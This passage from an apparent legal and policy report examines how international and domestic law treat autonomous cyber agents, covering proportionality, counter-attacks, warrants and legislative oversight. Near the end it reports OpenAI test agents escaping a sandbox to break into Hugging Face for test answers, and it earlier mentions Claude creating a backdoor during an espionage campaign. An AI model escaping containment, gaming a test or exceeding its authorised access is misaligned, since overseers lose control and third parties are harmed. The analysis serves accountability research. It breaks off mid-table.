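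The same figures would be more useful to the commander without the average. A person can weigh "two civilian systems, with a one-in-twenty chance of 400, possibly including hospitals" against delaying a brigade until Thursday.

### When is an excessive attack a crime?

A state can breach the proportionality rule without anyone committing a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally launch an attack "in the knowledge that such attack will cause" civilian harm that would be "clearly excessive". An attack breaches the ordinary rule if the expected harm is merely excessive. For the crime, the harm must also be weighed against the "overall" military advantage, and the Statute lists the crime only for international armed conflicts, not civil wars.

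The commander in the invented example would therefore be hard to convict. Under the Statute, knowing that a result will occur means being aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and a 5% chance of 400 outages falls well below that standard. A reasonable commander might still have refused to launch, and the state might have broken the law by going ahead. Wilmshurst and colleagues point out that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for a different crime, directing attacks against civilians, under customary law. A national court that applied the same standard here might convict someone who saw a serious danger to civilians and ignored it.

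A commander or operator whom the software misled is even less likely to be guilty. In another example from Wilmshurst and colleagues, an AI system identifies networks as military, and an operator with little time approves them as targets without being able to check its reasoning. The system then hits a civilian network. Wilmshurst and colleagues think the operator is unlikely to be liable for attacking civilian objects, because the operator neither intended nor foresaw that result. They add that a system could begin an operation that no person meant to start, and they question whether that would be an "attack" under war crimes law. The system itself cannot be a defendant, because the ICC tries only natural persons.

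The ICC prosecutor's *Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes*, issued on 3 December 2025, creates no separate rule for automated means. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* explains that the prosecutor considers the Statute technology-neutral, so conduct is a crime if it meets the Statute's definition, whatever tools were used. Using a software agent is therefore neither an offence in itself nor a defence. Under the policy, an operation is an attack at least if its actual or potential effects, direct or indirect, include death, injury or damage to civilian objects. The policy does not settle whether data alone is an object.

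The ICC prosecutor's policy recognises a need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility, according to the American Society of International Law. During the consultation on the draft, the ICC's bar association (ICCBA) had asked the prosecutor to explain in more detail how command responsibility applies when opaque or partly autonomous systems influence human decisions.

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for failing to control their subordinates. In 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on this basis, and Additional Protocol I now covers commanders who knew or should have known that a subordinate would break the law. The doctrine applies as usual if a soldier uses a software agent to commit a war crime and the commander ignores the warning signs. It is much harder to apply if the agent chose the unlawful target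 and no soldier knew, because there may have been no crime by a subordinate for the commander to prevent.

Evidence of what people knew may be easier to find than in a conventional bombing case, since digital operations tend to leave records of who did what. Those records also matter for later attacks. Suppose the malware in the example escapes on its first use and disables 400 civilian systems, and the commander receives a report that the same flaw will make it escape again. A commander who then launches it unchanged will find it much harder to claim ignorance of what it would do.

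## Can an automatic counter-attack be necessary and proportionate?

A commander with three weeks to plan can study the target, test the malware and ask who else uses the servers, but software that hits back at an intruder acts without this preparation for that particular intruder. It may also act in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict does not apply and the state needs another legal ground for interfering with foreign machines.

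Haataja therefore considers defence the harder case. Planners can largely foresee the effects of an offensive operation, but a program that counter-attacks automatically has to determine immediately who is attacking, how serious the attack is, which body of law applies and what that law allows. His example is an imaginary program called Chaos, loosely based on Mayhem, the winner of the 2016 machine contest. A state uses Chaos to protect its government networks and critical infrastructure. When another state attacks and blocking the traffic does not help, Chaos traces the attack to its source and acts there.

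How much law Chaos must apply correctly depends on what it does in the foreign computers. If it only collects information about who is responsible, few states would object. If it disrupts the computers, it probably violates the other state's sovereignty, and if it causes serious physical damage, it probably uses force. Disruption and damage both need a justification. Haataja thinks programmers could code some of the thresholds in advance, but not the political and strategic part of deciding that a state has suffered an "armed attack".

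His contrast holds best for tools like Stuxnet. An offensive agent given only a goal also encounters machines nobody has studied, and a defender who restricts its software to ten mapped servers may know those servers quite well. The difficulty comes from unfamiliar targets, which defenders face more often.

### MonsterMind and later systems

In August 2014 the magazine Wired published an interview with Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). He described a programme in development called MonsterMind, which would search internet traffic for the beginnings of a foreign cyber attack and block it. It could also be set to fire back with no human involved. Snowden worried that somebody in China, for example, could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and that the United States might hit a Russian hospital in response.

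Almost all public knowledge of MonsterMind comes from that interview, which does not establish that the NSA finished or used the programme. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, still mentions such NSA software only as an allegation. Official policy at the time was more cautious. A 2012 presidential directive required the United States to consider whether law enforcement or passive defences would be enough before it turned to active cyber defence, according to Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a paper from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia.

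Governments now speak openly about automating cyber defence, but they mostly describe research and ambitions. Stroppa lists eight states working on it, among them China, Russia, Britain and the United States. Australia's signals intelligence agency plans to build "AI-supported offensive and defensive cyber capabilities", and the country's defence scientists write of defending "at machine speed and scale". None of this shows that any state is using a system that strikes foreign computers without a person's approval. Japan's new power to disable attacking servers is the closest in purpose, but the reports describe police and the Self-Defense Forces using it, not software acting alone.

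### Three grounds for hitting back

International law offers a victim state three main ways to justify a response that would otherwise be unlawful. Their conditions differ a great deal.

| | Self-defence | Countermeasure | Plea of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | An armed attack or, on a disputed view, an imminent one | A breach of international law that injured the state | A grave and imminent peril to one of the state's essential interests |
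| Who must be behind it | A state; some governments and many scholars also accept non-state groups | A state | Nobody in particular |
| What must be true before acting | Peaceful means have failed or would probably fail | The injured state has called on the other to comply, normally with notice and an offer to negotiate | No other way exists to protect the interest |
| Limits on the response | No more force than stopping the attack requires | In proportion to the injury, temporary and, where possible, reversible | No serious harm to another state's essential interests |
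| May it involve force? | Yes | No, on the usual view | Disputed |

The threshold for self-defence is high and unclear. Britain gives the example of a cyber operation that interferes with a nuclear reactor and causes widespread loss of life. The United States says the right potentially applies to any illegal use of force, and France, Norway and Singapore accept that severe effects on critical infrastructure may sometimes be enough. When Stroppa wrote, no state had publicly called any cyber operation, including Stuxnet, an armed attack. A state that programs software to use force in self-defence would therefore be automating a judgement that governments had avoided making in public.

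Even an armed attack does not automatically permit a state to reply with force. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, explains that force must be a last resort. If a firewall or a software fix can reliably stop the attack, a forcible reply is unlawful, whether the state uses malware or missiles. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, writes that a state need not try every peaceful option first if it could reasonably expect those options to fail. He also cites the view that peaceful means are almost always inadequate once an armed attack is under way. That presumption suits tanks crossing a border better than a cyber attack, which the victim can sometimes end by disconnecting a machine.

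The classic statement of the rule comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state. In 1841, protesting at Britain's destruction of the steamboat Caroline, he demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that left "no moment for deliberation". He was describing an emergency so obvious that deliberation would add nothing, so software does not meet his test merely by acting too fast for anyone to deliberate. There was no doubt about who had sent the Caroline's passengers, but an intrusion from an unfamiliar server is seldom that obvious.

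A countermeasure aims to bring another state back into compliance, so the injured state must normally tell that state what it is doing wrong. In an urgent case, the injured state may skip the notice and the offer to negotiate. Stroppa argues that it must still call on the other state to stop, although some scholars doubt that this duty exists. Urgency also depends on the circumstances of each case, so software could not simply be set to treat every intrusion as urgent. Roscini says that states are also generally expected to demand an end to an attack before using force in self-defence, unless the demand would be futile. Software could send a demand in a millisecond, but the other government could not read it or comply before an automatic counter-attack took effect.

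The plea of necessity requires neither a culprit nor a breach of law, so it seems the most suitable for software. But the state must establish the peril objectively, and it cannot rely on the plea if the state itself contributed to the situation. France has said that it would decide on such a plea case by case, as a matter of political discretion. That position is hard to reconcile with leaving the decision to a program set in advance.

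### The hospital's server

Suppose intruders break into the network that controls a country's electricity substations and begin sending commands that could black out a city. They send the commands through a hijacked hospital server in a second country. The intruders are in a third country and may or may not work for its government. The victim's defensive software finds that its firewall is failing to block some of the commands. Four seconds after the first command, the software exploits a known flaw in the hospital's server and shuts down the server, where the hospital keeps its medication records.

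| Question | What the software could find out in seconds | What it would need from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the attack come from? | The address of the last server, and perhaps from a register that it belongs to a hospital | Where the intruders are and how they took over the server |
| Who is responsible? | Similarities to the code and methods of earlier attacks | Whether a government instructed or controlled the intruders |
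| How serious is it? | Which commands arrived and which equipment obeyed | Who would be hurt in a blackout; whether the government considers it an armed attack |
| Would something milder work? | Whether blocking traffic or isolating the substations stops the commands | Whether the hospital's state would help if asked |
| What will the response damage? | Some of the programs and connections on the server | Which patients depend on it, and whether staff have a backup |

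Current AI models can read a file of intelligence reports and write a reasoned opinion on who was behind an intrusion, so legal writers sometimes overstate the limits of software. Stroppa argues that programmers cannot encode qualitative judgements, relying partly on a 2010 article. Roscini, citing a 2019 ICRC report, writes that AI systems cannot understand the meaning of concepts. But models need access to the file and time to read it, and skilled intruders plant false clues to mislead this kind of analysis. If there is enough time for a model to do the work properly, there is often enough time to involve a person as well.

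The software also cannot determine which justification the state will need, because that depends on what happens on the wards after the server has gone down. If the medication records are unavailable for an hour and nobody suffers, most states would not call the shutdown a use of force, though some would call it a violation of sovereignty. If a patient dies because a nurse could not see an allergy warning, the case for calling it a use of force is much stronger.

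Self-defence is a weak justification for the counter-attack. Even if the commands amounted to an armed attack, isolating the substations might have stopped them. O'Meara adds that defensive force must be directed at the attacker and limited to military targets connected with the attack. Somebody misused a server in the hospital's state, but that did not make the state the attacker.

Some states and scholars would allow a victim to act against a non-state group on another state's territory if that state is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. France rejects this idea for cyber operations, and O'Meara considers it unsettled. If the hospital's state counted as unable because it could not stop the intruders within four seconds, every state would be unable to stop a fast attack, and the condition would protect nobody. Roscini is slightly more permissive, since he accepts strikes on infrastructure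 that an armed group is itself using, which might include a hijacked server. The harm to the hospital would still count in the proportionality assessment.

A countermeasure would target the wrong state. The hospital's state may have breached its duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to cause harm, but the software has no evidence that the state knew about this use. If the intruders' government was responsible, the victim could take countermeasures against that government, but they would not excuse a breach of the victim's obligations to the hospital's state.

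Switching the server back on may not undo all the harm from the shutdown, since a missed dose of medicine can do permanent damage. Margulies makes a similar point with the example of an attack that floods a financial network with traffic. The network recovers when the flood stops, but investors who could not sell their shares in the meantime may have lost money for good.

That leaves the plea of necessity, the state's best argument. The state can plead necessity without knowing who the intruders are, and a blackout across a city could well threaten an essential interest. The plea fails if isolating the substations would have worked. It might also fail if the state had ignored a warning about the flaw that let the intruders in, or if the shutdown seriously impaired an essential interest of the hospital's state. A small clinic's appointment list is probably not such an interest, but the only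 trauma centre in the country might be. If patients died, the state would also face the question of whether necessity can justify force at all. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may have to compensate the hospital.

So this counter-attack could be lawful only if no milder step would have worked, the disruption was slight and the state can show both afterwards. None of the three grounds expressly requires a person to approve the response as it happens. O'Meara notes that the victim first assesses necessity and proportionality in self-defence, but that other states or a court ultimately judge them objectively. Proportionality in attack differs significantly because it depends on what someone expected. In a counter-attack like this, software could reach a lawful result without any person weighing the case, although a state that relied on this would be taking a large risk with other people's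 hospitals.

### If the software blamed the wrong state

Suppose instead that the software strikes a government server in the country it identified as responsible, but that country had nothing to do with the intrusion.

If the response hits an innocent state and amounts to force, the victim has used force unlawfully, because that state had not carried out an armed attack. Stroppa warns of unintended escalation. The innocent state might claim self-defence if the damage were serious enough. If it also had an automatic system, the two states could attack each other several times before an officer on either side had read the first alert.

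O'Meara would stop the victim state earlier. He argues that necessity rules out force if the state cannot positively identify the attacker, even if the armed attack is real. He points out in a footnote that this is a problem for any automated defence that goes beyond passive measures. Stroppa finds no settled standard of proof for self-defence, so the certainty required is less clear than O'Meara's wording suggests. The Netherlands speaks of a heavy burden of proof, while France, Britain and the United States say they have no duty to disclose their evidence. A state might therefore be able to keep its evidence secret, but it would still need evidence.

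A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it blames the wrong state, its response is a breach of international law and it owes reparation. Such a mistake matters less under the plea of necessity, which does not depend on identifying who is responsible, but the plea fails if the state is wrong about the peril or the alternatives.

Mistakes do the least harm when the response is retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful. Retorsion needs no attribution, so Stroppa concludes that software could cautiously carry it out on its own. The software might block traffic from another country, or slow the intruder down and watch from inside a decoy system on the defender's network. She also suggests software that gains access to the intruder's network and then does nothing more until the government decides how to respond. This is less safe, because on the French view the entry itself may violate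 sovereignty.

### A margin for the victim

Margulies thinks strict limits on the response favour whoever attacks first. Nobody can calculate the effects of a cyber operation exactly, so a victim that must never exceed the original injury has to aim well below it. He would give the victim a "margin of appreciation", meaning some deference in deciding how strong the response should be. The European Court of Human Rights uses the same phrase for the latitude it gives states in applying rights such as free expression to their own societies.

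Margulies's main authority is a 1978 arbitration about air travel. France had refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on its way from San Francisco to Paris. The United States threatened to stop all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal held that this was not "clearly disproportionate", even though the French measure affected only flights with a change of plane. It added that judging the proportionality of countermeasures "can at best be accomplished by approximation". Margulies reasons that a response clearly weaker than the injury would be lawful even without this tolerance for approximation, so the tolerance helps a victim only if its response may go somewhat further.

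He would allow the victim only a limited margin. If hackers damage machinery at one defence plant, the victim could attack the control systems of several of the other side's defence plants, or briefly cut the power to its military, but it could not destroy the national grid. The victim gets this margin only if it takes feasible precautions, which he groups under reconnaissance, coordination, repairs and review. Many of these can be taken before any intrusion. For instance, a state might test in advance whether its firewalls would survive an all-out attack.

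Margulies mostly makes clear which of these rules are existing law and which are his proposals. The duty to take precautions already exists in armed conflict. He also treats it as existing law that a state can use its precautions as evidence that its response was proportionate. He proposes a separate duty to take precautions in self-defence and countermeasures, and believes the law is moving towards it. He also proposes that only states that took precautions should receive the margin. His boldest proposal is that states should have to spy on potential adversaries' networks where feasible, so that their software does not strike blindly. He presents the margin itself as a fair reading of the 1978 award, but this is an interpretation of existing law that others may not share.

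Support for the proposed duty is thin. Margulies cites the US Defense Department's manual, which says that cyber operations should not cause civilians unnecessary inconvenience even when they involve no force. Gary Brown, a specialist in the field, objects that this is American policy, not law. The Tallinn Manual calls for "considerable care" in countermeasures, but Margulies concedes that its experts may have meant care only as a way of showing proportionality.

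His reading of the arbitration is also open to doubt. The tribunal may have spoken of approximation because a ban on smaller planes is hard to compare with the closure of a route, rather than because it meant to defer to the United States. The United States had also only threatened to act, and France then let the flights continue until the tribunal decided. The threat gave France time to change its mind, which an automatic counter-attack would not do.

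The margin fits self-defence less well than countermeasures. The law of countermeasures compares the response with the injury, so a rule about how closely they must match makes sense there. In self-defence, O'Meara and Roscini both measure the response mainly against its purpose. A victim may use much more force than the attacker did if stopping the attack requires it, but may not use even a little more once the attack has been stopped. The relative scale of the attack and the response still matters as evidence. Roscini mentions a case in which the International Court of Justice found the destruction of two Iranian frigates and other vessels disproportionate to the mining of one American warship, which had not sunk. Margulies also says that force in self-defence must be tailored to preventing further attacks, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

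The choice of proportionality test matters more when software makes the decision. Roscini observes that a purely quantitative test would be easier for an algorithm, which could compare the scale of the attack with the scale of the reply. Most scholars reject that test, however, and under the purpose-based test the algorithm would have to weigh the need to stop an attack against harm of a quite different kind.

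O'Meara and Margulies also disagree about what a victim should do before it knows how large the attack is. O'Meara would limit the first response until the full threat is clear, while Margulies would let a careful victim go slightly too far. O'Meara's advice seems better for software, which can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anybody notices.

A margin over the amount of force also does not help a state that has hit the wrong target. Margulies would let the margin cover modest spillover into neutral states, but the hospital's state broke no rule, and it is hard to see why it should suffer for the victim's uncertainty. He would also presume a response disproportionate if the responding state could not be reasonably certain of avoiding excessive harm. The hospital counter-attack would probably fail that test, because nobody had mapped the server.

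Better reconnaissance would solve only part of the problem. In Margulies's main example, the imaginary state of Arcadia hides autonomous malware in the government networks of its rival Pacifica. When Pacifica attacks, the malware detects where the attack began and launches a counter-attack of similar scale. Without the malware, Arcadia might have blamed a third country, Ruritania. This method works against an expected enemy that attacks from its own networks. It would not have identified the people behind the hijacked hospital server unless Arcadia had already broken into every machine an intruder might use.

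Pacifica might also find the malware first. In Haataja's scenario, Chaos does so during a period of tension, when it finds foreign software in its own country's systems that could shut down power grids or open a dam's floodgates. O'Meara says that planting such software does not necessarily mean an attack is imminent, and both writers note that removing it may make force unnecessary. But a defensive program set to respond to imminent attacks would have to determine whether Arcadia had planted its malware for a restrained reply or for a first strike, and the code could be the same in both cases.

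## Can a warrant or ministerial approval cover what an agent later chooses to do?

Using software to break into a foreign network can be legal under international law but illegal at home. In most democracies, officials who hack need authority under national law, and without it they may commit the same computer misuse offences as anyone else. The authority usually comes from someone who has read an application and judged the intrusion necessary and proportionate. That person approves a plan, but an AI agent given only a goal works out much of its plan after the approval.

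### The British warrant

British law calls state hacking "equipment interference". Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a targeted warrant authorises interference with equipment to obtain communications, data about the equipment or other information. A chief officer decides police applications, while a Secretary of State personally decides those from an intelligence service. The minister must consider the interference necessary, for example for national security, and proportionate to its aim. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must then review and approve the decision before the warrant takes effect. If the minister considers the need urgent, the warrant can take effect without this approval, but it lapses after five working days unless the minister renews it with a commissioner's approval.

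Section 115 of the Act requires a warrant to name or describe its target, which may be a person, an organisation, a place or a group with a common purpose. The warrant must also describe the type of equipment and the conduct it authorises, but it need not list individual machines. It lasts six months. Under the government's *Equipment interference code of practice* (2025), a warrant against a company need not name the employees whose computers officers will enter.

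An ordinary warrant is therefore about as specific as Level 4 on Saito, Godsoe and Phan's scale, where a person fixes a site or a class of targets and software picks the computers. British law does not require a minister to choose the computers, so for the warrant's purposes it matters little whether an officer or an agent chooses them.

Along with the warrant, the minister sees the application, which should set out the expected methods, the outsiders whose privacy will suffer, the risks to the security of the equipment and to critical infrastructure, and anything that weakens the case for the warrant. The minister should refuse if less intrusive means could reasonably obtain the same material. A service that planned to use an agent could hardly describe its methods and risks without explaining how the agent behaves.

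### When the agent finds another way in

Suppose an intelligence service suspects a trading company of buying parts for a nuclear programme that is under UN sanctions. The minister issues a warrant that names the company, describes its mail servers and staff laptops, and authorises officers to enter them remotely and copy files about shipments. The officers give the job to an AI agent.

| What the agent does | Likely legal position | Why |
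|---|---|---|
| Copies shipping files from a laptop nobody knew about | Covered | The laptop belongs to the named company and is of a described type |
| Goes through an IT contractor's network because there is no other way in | Probably covered | A warrant also authorises conduct necessary to carry it out, including interference with other people's equipment |
| Copies the contractor's own correspondence | Not covered without a new approval | The contractor is a separate target |
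| Copies data from employees' phones | Not covered without a new approval | The warrant describes only servers and laptops |
| Records a live video call | Unlawful without an interception warrant | Incidental conduct cannot include live interception |
| Shuts down a server to delay a shipment | Outside this type of warrant | The aim is to disrupt, not to obtain information |

The contractor's network is the surprising case because, under the Code, incidental conduct is lawful even if it was unforeseen. Applicants should still describe the incidental conduct they can foresee. In one of the Code's examples, officers expect to find one device and find two. Without going back to the minister, they may examine both to learn which belongs to the target, and they then delete what they took from the other.

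The legal question is therefore whether the detour through the contractor's network was necessary, which is harder to show for an agent that tries forty routes at once. If the agent gets into the company both through the contractor and through a weak password on the company's own server, it did not need the contractor's network. An officer would probably have tried the password first, or could at least explain why not.

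The number of devices examined also matters. Examining two phones to find the right one is plausibly incidental, but an agent might examine two thousand devices in an office block for the same reason. Each examination would resemble the Code's example, but together they would amount to a search that neither the minister nor the judge considered.

When the agent reaches something outside the warrant, a person has to act. A senior official acting on the minister's behalf can add a target or a type of equipment to a "thematic" warrant, which covers several targets linked by an activity or an investigation. In an emergency, the head of the service or a senior colleague can also do this. The Act in effect makes modification an approval gate, because it requires whoever modifies the warrant to decide personally that the change is necessary and proportionate.

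The trading company's warrant has a single named target, and under the Code nobody may modify a warrant of that kind, so the service would need a new one for the phones or the contractor's letters. The Act's wording, at least as it stood in June 2023, is less strict and rules out only changes to the named person, organisation or place. Even when a warrant can be modified, the permitted changes concern only targets and equipment, so they cannot add a new kind of conduct. For example, if a warrant authorises officers to copy stored files, no modification can extend it to an agent switching on laptop microphones.

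In the espionage campaign of 2025, Claude copied a victim's database before a person approved the final selection of data. A British service could lawfully work in that order, because the permission it needs is the warrant, which comes before any intrusion. The backdoor account that Claude created would be harder to defend, because the Code requires services to minimise the risk that their hacking lets somebody else in.

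### Disruption and operations abroad

The service would need approval under an older law, the Intelligence Services Act 1994, to shut down the company's server. In the Code's example, officers need an equipment interference warrant if they want a security camera's footage, but not if they want to disable the camera, even if they end up with a copy of the footage.

The 1994 Act also covers many operations abroad. Under section 13 of the 2016 Act, the services must obtain an equipment interference warrant only if the hacking has a connection with the British Islands, and hacking a foreign computer from Britain counts as a connection. A minister also decides under the 1994 Act, but no Judicial Commissioner has to approve. Agents sent to disable foreign systems need one fewer approval than agents sent to copy files, although they can do more damage.

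### What the Commissioner's advisers say about AI

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees the use of these powers. In April 2025 its Technology Advisory Panel published an *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), a list of questions about the design, training and use of an AI model. The questions include why AI suits the task better than a rules-based program, what the consequences of false alarms and missed cases would be, and whether people can inspect results as fast as the model produces them. The panel states that the aid is neither the legal test of proportionality nor IPCO policy, and that its questions have no correct answers.

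The aid mainly suits the analysis of data that a service already holds, as does the panel's earlier *Proportionality aide memoire* (2022), which lists factors such as the gravity of the harm and the urgency of the need. A model that sorts ten million collected emails and shows forty to an officer affects which emails are read, but it doesn't enter another computer. An agent can read an email, find a password in it and log in to the next machine within a second. The aid does cover that step, with a question about whether human judgement is involved when a result triggers further data collection or another AI tool. If the answer is no, the aid does not make the operation unlawful, but a minister or judge who knew this might well hesitate to approve it.

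Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a critical report from November 2026, finds serious gaps in how the 2016 Act regulates the services' use of AI. The likely uses it lists, such as translation, summaries and profiling, are also mostly analysis. The Act's rules on intrusion are more specific, and the trading company example suggests they can cover many of an agent's choices if somebody checks the agent against the warrant.

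### Japan's commission

Under Japan's active cyber defence law, which parliament passed in May 2025, the police and the Self-Defense Forces must normally get approval from a new independent commission outside the government ministries before they enter an attacking server and disable it. If they have no time to ask, they may act first and inform the commission afterwards. For a server abroad, the police must also consult the foreign minister.

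The urgency exception covers situations in which governments are tempted to automate. If software has four seconds to stop an attack on a power grid, the commission can't approve in time, so the exception would apply to every such case. But the law gives the power to designated officers, who must judge that the danger requires action. It would be a stretch to read it as letting a program act without a decision from one of them. Britain's exception similarly postpones the judge's approval but still requires a minister to decide first.

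### Telling Congress within 48 hours

In the United States, the Defense Department must notify the defence committees of Congress of a sensitive military cyber operation within 48 hours. According to Deeks (2020) in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, the rule covers operations that are meant to take effect somewhere the United States is not already involved in hostilities, and that officials judge to have a medium or high probability of political retaliation, detection or collateral effects.

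This duty requires officials to report an operation but does not let Congress stop it. It is also hard to apply to an agent, because officials have to estimate the probability of detection or collateral effects, which depends on what the agent will choose to do. If their estimate is too optimistic, Congress could never hear about the operation. If the agent works for three weeks, officials might also argue that the 48 hours begin only when it has finished.

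Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that autonomous cyber tools could draw two states into hostilities without either government having considered the decision, and that legislatures are poorly placed to prevent this.

Part of the problem is that the people who oversee or approve cyber operations may not know enough about them. The US Congress spent months trying to see a classified policy on who may approve offensive cyber operations, and members who did see such papers might not understand the tools. Officials may not understand them either. In 2013 the director of national intelligence admitted that the National Security Agency had misdescribed a surveillance programme to a court, partly because different parts of the agency did not share an understanding of how it worked.

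Once a tool that can reach outside the state's own network is running, there is also no time to consult Congress or anyone else about a particular counter-attack before the tool launches it. Many constitutions let governments respond to sudden attacks without asking parliament, and the US government claims it needs prior approval only for something close to a full-scale war. Oversight afterwards is harder too, because journalists cannot visit the battlefield and somebody has to turn the software's logs into an account that a committee can follow.

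Secrecy and weak legislatures would explain much of this even without autonomy. Britain's government promised in 2011 to let the House of Commons debate military deployments in advance, except in emergencies, but in 2018 it bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites without a prior debate. Deeks notes that most highly autonomous cyber operations would fall outside that promise anyway. Few legislatures debated individual cyber operations when people carried them out by hand, so autonomy reduces legislative oversight less than her title suggests.

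The loss may be greater inside the government. The foreign ministry can still call an officer who is preparing a strike by hand, but it has no time to intervene when a program strikes in milliseconds. Deeks also sees an opportunity for diplomats and civilian lawyers, who rarely have a say in the middle of a battle. Because people write the software's rules months in advance, these officials could help write them. She adds that a transparent algorithm might be easier to audit than a human decision-maker.

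She suggests that legislatures could hire technical staff, create cyber security committees and send the 48-hour reports to the foreign affairs and intelligence committees as well. They could also pass laws that set out which adversaries autonomous tools may act against and what effects are acceptable, and that require hard stops on escalation. Money is an obstacle for some legislatures. Hungary's parliamentary defence committee, for example, had a budget of about €4,000 in 2004.

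### Notice when the agent is deployed

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling legislatures about these operations earlier. The government would notify a security-cleared parliamentary committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify who deployed and commanded the system, the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, and would confirm that somebody had assessed proportionality. The committee could question the reviewers in a closed session and would publish a summary with the secrets removed.

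The questioning is meant to keep the assessment from becoming a formality. Officials can easily write that they assessed proportionality, but several of them would find it harder to invent consistent answers about what they weighed and when. Malik and colleagues admit that nobody has tested this directly on such committees, and they cite older research suggesting that legislators avoid such laborious oversight.

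Most committees could not legally receive the notice. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that the laws giving them access to secrets often bar them from reviewing particular or ongoing operations. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee may consider an operation on this basis only if the committee and the prime minister are both satisfied that it is over. Australia's committee may not review particular operations at all, and France's may not see the instructions for ongoing ones. Only the US intelligence committees might be able to receive the notice, and only for covert action, not military operations. Malik and colleagues recommend something closer to Canada's system, in which a minister who blocks a review of an ongoing operation must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends.

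Their account of American military operations omits the 48-hour rule for sensitive cyber operations that Deeks describes. They contrast quarterly briefings on cyber operations with a different 48-hour rule, for lethal operations against named people, and conclude that Congress never learns of a particular deployment. Under the rule they omit, Congress should already hear about some individual cyber operations, although only after they have happened.

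Malik and colleagues would count the notice period from authorisation instead. That would be a real improvement for an operation that runs for weeks, but a fast agent could still finish before the notice arrived. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates finished one mass theft in about 34 hours.

The proposal also exempts purely defensive tools, to avoid discouraging governments from protecting their networks. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover software that automatically disables a hijacked hospital server in another country. Deeks draws a better line at the edge of the state's own network, since a tool that acts beyond it can start a conflict whatever its purpose.

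A notice also can't be more informative than the order behind it. If officials told the agent only to disrupt an enemy's fuel supply, they can list little more than the fuel supply as the target. A committee that received such a notice would at least learn that nobody had chosen the specific targets.

### Approving a class of operations

A government lawyer could reply that approving a class of operations in advance is already normal. Two examples in the Code show how far Britain allows this. In a trafficking investigation with three known suspects, the warrant must name all three, and officers need a modification to add a fourth. But when a service wants to identify visitors to a terrorist website and cannot yet name them, the warrant describes them as people known to use equipment to access that site. Officers may then hack each visitor they find without seeking further approval. Under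 the 1994 Act, a minister can also authorise acts abroad by description.

The reply works well for the website. Software can check about as reliably as an officer whether somebody visited it, and a minister can form some idea of how many people that will be. The reply works less well when the description requires judgement. A warrant might cover "persons helping the company to evade sanctions", which could include the shipping clerk who typed the address. Officers also have to interpret such words, but they can ask a lawyer before they enter the clerk's laptop, whereas an agent might misjudge the same question four hundred times in a night.

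Congress approved a class of military cyber operations in 2018. The president and the defence secretary may order them if they determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of cyber attacks on the United States, and the operations must be aimed at disrupting that campaign. Deeks thinks this may restrict autonomous tools, because a tool that relies on this authority has to identify the state it is responding to. The military could program it to respond only to the known methods of those four states, but she points out that another state could then imitate one of them to provoke a fight.

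A class approval also relies on somebody noticing when the class was too broad. In another of the Code's examples, a service urgently needs to hack a group of people who meet regularly, and cannot name them individually. If it later learns that only some of them matter, it must reconsider whether the warrant is still necessary and proportionate, and may have to narrow it. Officers who work through the group over several weeks have time to learn this, but an agent could enter every device on the first night, within the terms of the warrant, before anyone learns that the class was too broad. The service could avoid this by making the agent pause after the first few devices.

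A pause does not help if the minister cannot estimate the intrusion at all. Under the Code, the minister should not issue a warrant unless both the minister and the judge can foresee the interference with privacy well enough to judge whether it is necessary and proportionate. They need not foresee every machine, but a request to "find out what this government is planning, by any route" gives them almost nothing to assess, and they should refuse it whether a person or an agent would carry it out.

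The service might then ask for a bulk warrant, which exists partly for cases where nobody can assess every intrusion in advance. Bulk warrants are only for intelligence about people overseas, and they add a second stage of control, after collection, that limits which material officers may examine. That protects the people whose messages the agent has copied, but it can't prevent damage during the copying, such as a crashed hospital server.

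## What are companies answerable for when their software acts without a human decision?

A company cannot get a warrant to hack, so it may enter a computer only with permission from whoever controls that computer. If its software exceeds that permission, the consequences depend on computer crime statutes, reporting rules and ordinary civil law. All of these became relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI's software broke into another company's systems without anyone telling it to.

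### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure, reached a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials. The company did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

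OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been measuring how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a research prototype that it never intended to release. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The models escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and went to get them, though nobody at OpenAI had picked Hugging Face as a target.

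According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's timeline, dates the attack to 9–13 July and counts 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

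The technical report also shows what people at OpenAI had noticed beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
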